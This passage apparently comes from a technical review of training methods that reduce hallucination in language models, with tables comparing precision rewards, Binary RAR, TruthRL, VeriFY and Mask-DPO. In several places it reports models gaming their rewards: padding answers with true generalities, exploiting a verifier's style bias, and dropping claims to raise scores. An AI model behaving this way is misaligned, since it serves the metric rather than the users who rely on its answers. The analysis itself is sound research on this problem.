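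| Then online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Then online, all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Then online, all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Matching the lengths worked as intended, since the DPO model made slightly more supported claims than the untrained one. But GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers, probably because the pairs were chosen without regard to relevance. The online model with the relevance reward matched DPO's precision and won 54.4% of comparisons, 16.6 points more than DPO. The online run without the relevance reward led DPO by 5.7 points, and the reward added the other 10.9.

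Claim counts can be misleading. The row for precision and detail has the lowest win rate in the table, because the model filled its answers with true generalities. It also has the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, so a researcher who looked only at those two columns would have picked it as the best.

The paper's main model achieved its 23% gain in supported claims with rewards for precision and relevance and the detail weight set to zero. Rewarding precision alone also did not shorten the answers, possibly because the precision reward has an extra 1 in its denominator, so one correct claim earns only 0.5 while ten earn 0.91.

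Other precision rewards have cut detail severely. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that combines two kinds of signal. The researchers sample eight answers from the starting model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the important supported ones as a checklist. One signal measures how much of the checklist a new answer covers and how often the answer contradicts the checklist. The other is a small model's estimate of how likely the answer's claims are to be true, averaged across the claims. The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B performed with different weights on these signals. An answer with 32 supported claims gets the maximum recall score.

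| Weight on coverage / accuracy within the checklist / estimated truth | Claim precision | Recall | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 67.9% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

The precision and recall figures come only from the LongWiki questions. On LongFact, recall stayed about the same even when all the weight was on estimated truth, so the size of the loss depends on the questions. The win rates near 95% also make the method look better than it is, because the starting model had not been trained as an assistant.

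### Binary RAR and its all-or-nothing reward

Chen and colleagues drop partial credit altogether. Their pass-or-fail reward, introduced earlier, is the core of a method called Binary RAR (short for retrieval-augmented reward), which works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 selects real chatbot prompts that call for checkable facts. For each one, a program searches Google and saves up to ten web pages, and the researchers discard prompts with fewer than three.
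2. During training, the model writes several answers to a prompt. A search program picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages for each answer.
3. Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together. The answer earns 1 if Qwen finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.
4. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt.

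The verifier processes two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time because it checks each answer in one pass instead of claim by claim.

Adding an easy true statement can raise an answer's claim precision, but it doesn't raise the Binary RAR reward, because an answer with an error still scores 0 and one without still scores 1. Binary RAR therefore removes the incentive to pad answers, but it strengthens the incentive to leave claims out. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 20 claims earns the reward 36% of the time, one with 10 claims earns it 60% of the time, and one with a single claim earns it 95% of the time.

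The penalty for straying from the reference model works against this but can easily be too weak. Suppose the reference model writes a one-claim answer once in a thousand attempts. If a model switched to such answers entirely, its log-ratio would be about 6.9, and the penalty would reduce its reward by 0.007 points at $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.02 at $\beta = 0.003$. In the example above, switching from 20 claims to one raises the reward by 0.59. On these figures, neither penalty would prevent a shift to short answers indefinitely, and a larger $\beta$ mainly slows it. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, though, only the larger value kept the answers informative, and the smaller one also lowered the AlpacaEval score.

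The right setting seems to vary by model, since it was 0.003 for the main 4-billion-parameter model but 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter one, which kept its AlpacaEval score. Training also stopped if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The final comparison uses the same benchmarks, so a good result there is somewhat less impressive.

The table compares training methods on Qwen3-8B. The first two columns give the share of claims that were wrong. PopQA is a set of short factual questions, and AlpacaEval is a length-corrected win rate.

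| Training | Biographies | Other long answers | Wrong answers on PopQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Online, judge of overall quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Online, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| Online, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 53.9% |

Binary RAR made the fewest errors and barely changed the AlpacaEval score, while the VeriScore reward, which gives partial credit, lowered it by 12.5 points. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the VeriScore reward lowered the score by only 3.3 points. This reward seems to have lacked the relevance term that restored the win rate in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The comparison therefore shows that Binary RAR beats a reward for precision alone, but it doesn't test the fuller reward from that paper.

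Biographies lost about 16 of their 30 claims on average, and nearly all the lost claims were wrong. They kept 8.6 correct claims, whereas cutting the same number of claims at random would have left only about 4. Mask-DPO's biographies also kept nearly all their supported claims, but they lost far fewer wrong ones. The gain does not depend on the verifier's leniency towards claims that no page contradicts, because the final evaluation counted every unsupported claim as wrong.

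Chen and colleagues tried three alternatives to see which part of the design mattered. They turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score with a 50% threshold, rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, and had the verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10. All three hurt performance on AlpacaEval. When rewarded for uncontradicted claims, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. When rewarded for the 0-to-10 rating, it exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

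DPO had different effects in the two studies. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, it nearly matched online training on precision but made the answers much less helpful. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the error rate on biographies by less than a third as many percentage points as Binary RAR did, with little harm to helpfulness. Both studies matched the lengths of the two answers in each preference pair, but they used different starting models and different fine-tuning before DPO, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. One possible explanation is that DPO changed the model more in the first study, improving precision more but also doing more harm to helpfulness.

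### When a guess pays

For a short question, the choice is between answering and abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - k(1-p)$$

points from answering. This is more than 0 only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

| Cost of a wrong answer, $k$ | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
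| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Most tests count only right answers, which sets $k$ to 0. A guess then can't lower the score and might raise it, so a model that always guesses will outscore one with the same knowledge that abstains when unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument well known in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. They also argue that, because of what training optimizes, a model would make errors even if its training text contained none.

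The same rule can determine which claims belong in a long answer. With $k = 3$, the model in the chemist example should state her nationality, field and university but leave out the year of her degree. With $k = 1$, it should include all four. Unlike claim precision, this scoring does not reward a model for dropping claims it is nearly sure of.

Binary RAR sets a stricter standard on short questions than any finite $k$. Neither a right answer nor "I don't know" contradicts anything, so both earn 1, while a wrong answer earns 0. A model that abstained on every question would therefore earn the full reward. Only the penalty for straying from the original model and the early end to training keep it answering.

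The result on PopQA was nevertheless a good trade. Chen and colleagues report the error rates, the accuracy on attempted questions and how often the trained model abstained. These give the following counts for every 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 204 | 712 | 84 |
| After Binary RAR | 180 | 268 | 552 |

With training, correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. That is 24 fewer right answers and 444 fewer wrong ones, or about 18 wrong answers avoided for each right one lost. Training is therefore a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about one eighteenth of the reward for a right one. The model's knowledge seems intact. When Chen and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training.

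The trained model still guesses too often for many purposes. Only 40% of the answers it attempts are right, so at $k = 1$ it scores −88 points per 1,000 questions, while a model that always abstained would score 0. The trade-off was less favourable on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, where the model lost about 47 right answers and avoided 217 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. A guess among a few options is right fairly often, so abstaining loses more right answers.

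### TruthRL and R-Tuning

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the three-way scoring directly as a reward, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the case $k = 1$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the model is more than 50% confident.

The model doesn't need to estimate its confidence during training, because each answer's reward is compared with the average for its group, which reflects how often the model is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. If the model answers a question eight times, with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is −0.375. "I don't know" scores above that, so training makes it more probable. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.375, and abstaining becomes less probable. If everything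 but a right answer earns −1, abstaining never scores higher than a wrong answer, and the model soon stops doing it.

Wei and colleagues compared this with R-Tuning, a supervised method from 2024. In their version, the model answers each training question 256 times. If it is never right, they replace the correct label with "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model on all the labels. A question therefore counts as known if the model gets it right even once, which is a far lower threshold than 50%.

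The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over four sets of questions.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Online, right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
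| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Online, right or wrong only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When answering from memory, the R-Tuning and TruthRL models abstained about equally often, but the share of questions answered correctly fell by 12 points with R-Tuning and by only one point with TruthRL. The abstention rate alone would not have shown this difference, which was even larger on arithmetic word problems. Before this training, the model answered 83.0% of those problems correctly. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of them, while the TruthRL model answered 84.6% correctly.

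Models trained with TruthRL give fewer right answers than models trained only on whether an answer is right or wrong. The drop is about 6 points when they answer from memory and 8 when they are given documents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a mistake would harm the user.

DPO did much worse. With documents, one round on fixed preference pairs left 51.1% of answers wrong. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. The verifier also mattered. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model verifier with a simple rule-based one, the model abstained on about 96% of questions from their main test set, CRAG, and got almost none right, possibly because simple rules reject right answers with unexpected wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

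A developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $a$ instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward when $p - (1-p) > a$, or $p > (1+a)/2$. The table shows results on CRAG, with documents.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
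| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining, because it gives the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by 1.1 points and wrong ones by 7.5. Raising it to +0.5 reduced right answers by another 6.1 points and wrong ones by only 3.6. But the recommendation depends on giving abstentions no value. If an abstention is worth half as much to the user as a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 to 49.2.

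Right-minus-wrong scores can also make very different models look alike. Wei and colleagues tested o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models from 2025, and a larger Llama model. MuSiQue contains multi-step questions.

| | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: "I don't know" | MuSiQue: right | MuSiQue: wrong | MuSiQue: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66.3% | 33.1% | 0.6% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
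| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 46.2% | 43.3% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.5% | 26.4% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with TruthRL | 57.9% | 17.3% | 24.8% | 23.2% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

On MuSiQue, o3 and the trained Llama model both score close to zero, but o3 answers nearly every question and is right half the time, while the Llama model abstains on more than half of the questions. Someone who can check each answer might prefer o3, but the Llama model is probably the better choice for anyone who can't.

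### Teaching a model to check itself

A model might abstain more selectively if it tested its answer before giving it. This is the idea of VeriFY, the method in Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?* It uses supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of checking, built as follows:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a related question that tests the answer, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about something it implies.
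3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

Altinisik and colleagues keep an example only if the first answer was right and the check found agreement, or if the first answer was wrong and the check found disagreement. Some of these examples still contain false answers, which the model could learn as facts, so training in the version below ignores everything up to the last false answer, much as Mask-DPO ignores misleading sentences.

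*Knowledge probing*, the comparison method, takes one answer to each training question and replaces it with "I don't know" if it is wrong. Both methods were used to train Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA questions. HotpotQA has harder questions that often need two facts.

| | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: answer rate | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: wrong | HotpotQA: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
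| Before training | 77.0% | 22.0% | 99.1% | 37.0% | 46.7% | 83.7% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 71.2% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 84.7% | 30.8% | 25.9% | 56.6% |

On TriviaQA, VeriFY reduced right answers by 2.3 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points. Knowledge probing removed slightly more wrong answers but reduced right answers by 12.7 points. VeriFY is the better choice on TriviaQA unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.4 times the credit for a right one.

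The two methods are closer on HotpotQA. Knowledge probing cut the answer rate to 24.1% and lost more than half of the right answers, much as Trust-Align's models were overcautious when their documents contained the answer. But VeriFY left three times as many wrong answers as knowledge probing. The two methods score equally at $k \approx 0.9$, so knowledge probing is slightly ahead if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. Altinisik and colleagues' own score favours VeriFY on both tests. It weighs errors differently, combining accuracy on attempted questions with the share of questions the model previously answered correctly and still attempts.

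Like other methods based on agreement, VeriFY cannot catch self-consistent errors.

### A trade-off in tool use

Some models can call outside programs, or tools, to look up the weather or search a database. These models can hallucinate by inventing a tool that they don't have. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DPO could stop this without making a model worse at using real tools.

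The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B, already trained with reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools. In preference pairs where the necessary tool was missing, the chosen answer stated this and the rejected one invented the tool and its output. In pairs where the tool was available, the chosen answer used it and the rejected one refused. These pairs were included to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

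| | Hallucinates with no tools | Hallucinates with only an irrelevant tool | Score on real tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With a prompt against inventing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reversed about 60% of the rise in hallucination, but also nearly half of the gain in tool use. This looks much like undoing part of the earlier training. Yin and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but one DPO experiment on one model cannot establish that. The experiment does show that including preference pairs against needless refusal doesn't guarantee that a model stays useful. Because it tested for invented tools, its figures are weak evidence of how large the trade-off is for factual claims.

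### Letting the user choose

Reward weights and abstention rewards set the balance between accuracy and useful detail during training, but one user may want a quick list of leads and another only what is certain. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident".

To create the training examples, Mistral-7B wrote biographies and GPT-4 split each one into claims. Mistral was then asked whether each claim was true, and the probability it gave to "True" was used as its confidence. Claims were removed one by one, starting with the least confident, until the share of correct claims reached a target. GPT-4 then joined the remaining claims into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Because removal stopped once the target was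 met, examples with lower targets kept more detail.

They tested the model on biographies of 183 other people. The table shows how often an answer met the target.

| | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Instructing the model to meet a given accuracy did nothing useful without training. With training, the model's answers became more accurate as the requested accuracy rose, and at a given accuracy they contained at least as many claims as before. But the control is still unreliable, since more than four in five answers fall short when the user asks for 80% accuracy.

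The last column also shows that a user who wants 90% accuracy would do better to ask for 100%. Requests for 100% succeed 23.6% of the time, compared with 12.6% for requests for 90%, and an answer with no errors meets the 90% target too. The model has learned to say less when the request is stricter, but not to match the requested percentage.

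## Testing whether the gains carry over to new topics and tasks

Developers can't collect preference pairs for every subject users ask about, so they hope that a model trained on biographies of actors will also make fewer errors about botanists, treaties and medicines. Most results so far come from test prompts much like the training prompts, and results on other prompts can be very different. For example, Context-DPO made Llama-3-8B better at following altered passages in the method's own format but much worse at following them in multiple-choice science questions.

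### Four kinds of transfer

A test can differ from the training data in four ways:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Topics | Train on biographies of actors, test on biographies of chemists |
| Question types | Train on requests for biographies, test on questions with a false premise |
| Answer lengths | Train on paragraphs, test on answers of a few words |
| Source | Train on answers from memory, test on answers from a supplied document or an image |

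Many tests change several things at once. Going from biographies to trivia changes the question type, the answer length and usually the scoring, because trivia answers are either right or wrong. If the model then does badly, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A sound test changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, including the grader and the sampling settings. It also includes results on the same prompts from the model before this training. Both sets of results should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a habit of saying less can carry over as easily as accuracy.

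A new test prompt can still cover a topic from training. If a training question asks who wrote *Middlemarch* and a test question asks for George Eliot's best-known novel, the test partly measures memorisation. To address this, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, searched for similar questions, had a language model decide whether two of them asked for the same fact, and removed the overlapping test questions.

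A model's recall also depends on the direction of the question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked models about facts from Wikipedia in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. A test that uses only one direction can therefore misrepresent what a model has learned.

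Some results from earlier sections show transfer. F-DPO improved scores on TruthfulQA, which has a different type of question from F-DPO's training data. Training with Binary RAR on long answers also reduced errors on short questions.

### Five methods trained on biographies

The broadest test of preference pairs about facts comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several biographies of each of a list of famous people, scored them with FActScore and paired the higher-scoring answers with the lower-scoring ones. This gave about 2,750 pairs for each model. They then trained each model with five methods:

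- DPO;
- RSO, in a simplified version that stops widening the gap between two answers once it reaches a set size;
- IPO, which aims for a fixed gap to avoid overfitting;
- KTO, the method that FactAlign builds on, here in a simplified version that uses pairs;
- CPO, which drops the reference model and adds a term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability.

The tests consisted of 44 new biographies, 100 open-ended requests (such as explaining the company Hypermarcas), 986 questions with a false premise and 946 short factual questions. One false-premise question is why Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein won the 1921 prize, and Niels Bohr won the 1922 prize. A typical short question is which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

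The first two columns show FActScores, and the last two show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and training | Biographies | Open-ended | False premise | Short factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| DPO | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| RSO | 87.6 | 62.2 | 35.8 | 65.1 |
| IPO | 85.7 | 64.3 | 37.0 | 64.7 |
| KTO | 82.9 | 61.3 | 44.0 | 60.9 |
| CPO | 89.2 | 62.3 | 34.5 | 67.4 |
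| Llama 3, before | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| RSO | 89.8 | 70.9 | 47.3 | 70.8 |
| IPO | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.8 | 56.2 |
| KTO | 86.2 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| CPO | 91.3 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 67.2 |

Open-ended answers improved in nine of ten cases, usually by two or three points, but short factual answers got worse in all ten. On false-premise questions, DPO raised Llama 2's accuracy from 23.0% to 36.2% but lowered Llama 3's from 82.9% to 56.0%. With nearly a thousand questions, the margin of error is about three points, so both changes are too large to be due to chance.

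Yuan and colleagues summarise their results as small gains or losses, with a maximum drop of 8.47%. That figure matches the fall in Llama 3's average over all four tests after RSO training, but the same model lost 35.6 points on the false-premise questions. Averaging hides both this loss and Llama 2's large gains.

The biography results are less certain because there were only 44 prompts. If individual biography scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, their average would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points, close to the size of DPO's gains. FActScore was also used both to label the training pairs and to score the biographies.

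Nobody has explained why false-premise accuracy rose for Llama 2 but fell for Llama 3. One possibility is that every chosen answer in the training data complies with the request, so training makes a model less likely to challenge the user. This would affect Llama 3 more, because it often challenged false premises before training and Llama 2 rarely did. It doesn't explain why Llama 2 improved, though.

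### Did the training change too little?

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for the poor transfer. The first is *under-alignment*, where the training is too superficial to change the model's behaviour on other kinds of prompt. The second is *over-alignment*, where the model learns irrelevant features of the biographies, such as a vague style, and applies them everywhere.

To decide between the two, they measured how much training had changed the model's choice of words. The trained model writes an answer. For each token in the answer, the original model receives the same preceding text, and a program checks how highly the original model ranks that token. If the trained model ranks "producer" first but the original model ranks it fourth, "producer" is a *shifted* token.

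Shifted tokens were almost three times as common in Llama 2's biographies as in its open-ended answers. The researchers conclude that under-alignment is the main cause.

This explains why open-ended answers improved so little, but it doesn't explain the losses on other tests. The analysis covers only Llama 2 and the two kinds of long answer, both of which improved. It leaves out the false-premise and short questions, where the losses occurred, and Llama 3, which had the largest losses. A model whose accuracy falls by 27 points has clearly changed its behaviour. In a short answer, one shifted token can change "Russian" to "Polish".

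Another of their experiments counts against under-alignment as an explanation for the results on short questions. If the training had been too weak, more of it should have helped. But when they trained Llama 2 on more biography pairs, its accuracy on short questions fell sharply, and its scores for biographies and open-ended answers soon stopped rising.

The researchers grouped pairs of answers by the gap between their FActScores and trained on equal numbers of pairs from each group. Training on pairs with a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 transferred better than training on pairs with a larger gap, perhaps because answers that differ greatly in accuracy also tend to differ in other ways.

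### Pairs about a single fact

Yuan and colleagues propose to add pairs that each concern one fact, in a method they call APEFT:

1. ChatGPT splits the biographies in the existing pairs into claims.
2. The model being trained judges several times whether each claim is true or false.
3. A program keeps only the claims that the model judges correctly some of the time.
4. The question becomes the prompt, a correct verdict becomes the chosen answer and a wrong verdict becomes the rejected one.

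If the model answers "true" seven times out of ten to the claim that Tom Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, "true" becomes the chosen answer and "false" the rejected one. The answers in each pair differ in almost nothing except the verdict, so the model has few irrelevant differences to learn.

The researchers added 2,063 such pairs to each model's training data. As a control, they instead added ordinary trivia questions about the same famous people, again choosing ones the model only sometimes answered correctly. The table shows results averaged over the five training methods.

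| Model and training pairs | Biographies | Open-ended | False premise | Short factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before training | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Biographies only | 86.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 64.6 |
| Plus trivia questions | 87.1 | 63.4 | 23.0 | 71.8 |
| Plus true-or-false claims | 87.9 | 64.9 | 35.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3, before training | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Biographies only | 88.4 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 67.7 |
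| Plus trivia questions | 88.7 | 68.7 | 54.8 | 80.2 |
| Plus true-or-false claims | 87.7 | 67.7 | 84.7 | 76.6 |

Single-fact pairs clearly helped with short questions. On Llama 3, they also restored false-premise accuracy to its original level but lowered the score for open-ended answers below its starting point. On Llama 2, they improved open-ended answers and had little effect on false-premise accuracy. Small differences may be unreliable, because the published table lists identical biography results for the two Llama models in one of the trivia runs, which looks like a copying error.

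Adding trivia pairs as a control lowered false-premise accuracy in all ten cases, although it improved short answers more than adding true-or-false claims did. Every trivia pair teaches the model to answer the question as asked, whereas a true-or-false pair teaches it to judge whether a statement is right, which it also needs to do when a question has a false premise. In these experiments, what carried over seems to depend less on the facts in the training pairs than on what they taught the model to do with a question.

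### How Mask-DPO did on new topics and on biographies

Mask-DPO's results are more encouraging. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about 2,682 topics and tested it on the same type of question about different topics, where the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. They also tested the model on 183 biographies, which differ from the training data in question type and length.

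| Biographies | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3% | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| DPO with pairs labelled by FActScore | 38.0% | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.4% | 12.2 | 15.2 |

After Mask-DPO training, the biographies had about half as many wrong claims, but also more than a quarter fewer correct ones. Removing the same number of claims at random would have left about 9.5 correct and 17.9 wrong, a worse result than the model's. Still, the number of correct claims fell, so the higher precision comes entirely from leaving claims out.

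The two training methods have similar FActScores, 38.0% and 39.4%, but produce very different biographies. Those from Mask-DPO contain 8.7 fewer wrong claims than those from ordinary DPO, but also 3.8 fewer correct ones. Mask-DPO is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong claim is more than about 0.43 times the benefit of a correct one.

The biographies are a better check than most because ANAH-v2, the program that labelled the training data, did not grade them. But they are only one new task, and it closely resembles the training task, since both ask for a few paragraphs of facts about a subject.

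### More topics or more questions about each topic

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between covering more topics and asking more questions about each. Gu and colleagues compared these options by training on subsets of their data. The table gives the share of correct sentences on the test topics.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
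|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

With 2,682 questions, covering all the topics instead of a third of them raised the score by four points. With 5,364 questions, the advantage shrank to 1.5 points. ANAH-v2 was the only grader, however. The researchers also point out that each addition of topics raised the score more than each addition of questions, but this is not separate evidence, because both columns of scores end at the same figure and the one that starts lower must rise more.

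They then tested whether it matters which topics the training covers. They represented each topic's meaning as a list of numbers and used these to split the training topics into those near the test topics and those far from them. When they measured distance with Llama's own internal representations, training on near topics gave 73.4% correct sentences and training on far topics gave 68.9%. When they used another model's representations, the gap was below one point, about the same as between two random groups. InternLM2-7B showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap of 2.4 points when they used its own representations.

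Gu and colleagues explain this by hypothesizing that each model stores topics like points on its own map. On this view, a model hallucinates when it confuses two nearby topics, for instance by attributing one chemist's university to another. Training on one topic separates it from its neighbours, which also helps the model answer questions about those neighbours.

The distance effect fits this hypothesis, but it is small compared with the overall gain. Before training, 49.2% of Llama's sentences were correct. Training on far topics alone raised this by almost 20 points, and training on near topics raised it by 24, so about four fifths of the improvement did not require near topics. A general change, such as leaving out doubtful details, is a simpler explanation for most of the transfer.

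### New knowledge or better selection

The preference pairs contained no facts about the test topics, so training cannot have taught the model those facts directly. It could still have helped the model recall more of its stored facts or leave out low-confidence claims.

Gu and colleagues argue that training changed the model at a deeper level. They compared the model before and after training by sampling up to 256 answers to each question and having ANAH-v2 pick the best one.

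| Share of correct sentences in the best answer | 1 sample | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 73.4% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| After Mask-DPO | 70.7% | 89.8% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| Difference in points | 22.9 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 13.1 |

Earlier work on mathematics found that the difference between a trained and an untrained model disappears as the number of samples grows, which suggests the untrained model could already produce the right answers and training only made them more likely. Here a 13-point difference remained at 256 samples, which the researchers take as proof that training altered the model's internal knowledge.

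The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The difference shrank by over 40% and might have shrunk further with more samples. The score is the share of correct sentences, so the best of 256 answers may well be short or vague. A model that has learned to say less will produce more such answers and score higher, even if it has gained no knowledge. ANAH-v2 also chose the best answers, graded them and labelled the training data, so its mistakes could favour the trained model at every step.

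Short questions give a cleaner test because a model cannot improve its accuracy on them by leaving out details. Yang and colleagues used online reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told the models to answer without reasoning first. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

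They also repeated the sampling test. After training, one or two samples contained the right answer about as often as 16 or 32 samples had before. With 256 samples, most of the difference between the trained and untrained models disappeared. Training had mainly made the models more likely to give right answers that they could already produce occasionally. Some of the untrained model's successes in 256 attempts could be lucky guesses, so this test may overstate what that model knew.

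The corrected answers fit this account. For test questions where a model's most probable answer was wrong, the researchers counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 random samples. Training corrected about 52% of the answers when the right one appeared 9 to 16 times, and still corrected 6–13% when it never appeared. A fact that doesn't appear in 128 samples is therefore not necessarily missing from the model.

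DPO on a fixed set of pairs improved recall only slightly, raising accuracy by an average of one percentage point, compared with ten for online reinforcement learning. These averages exclude SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions on which no method helped. So DPO's larger gains on long answers in other studies probably come mostly from the model omitting doubtful claims, as the counts for Mask-DPO's biographies also suggest.

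How much a model could gain from better recall depends on how much it has stored. Calderon and colleagues measured how much 13 models had stored, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original article up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in two wordings and both directions.

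GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

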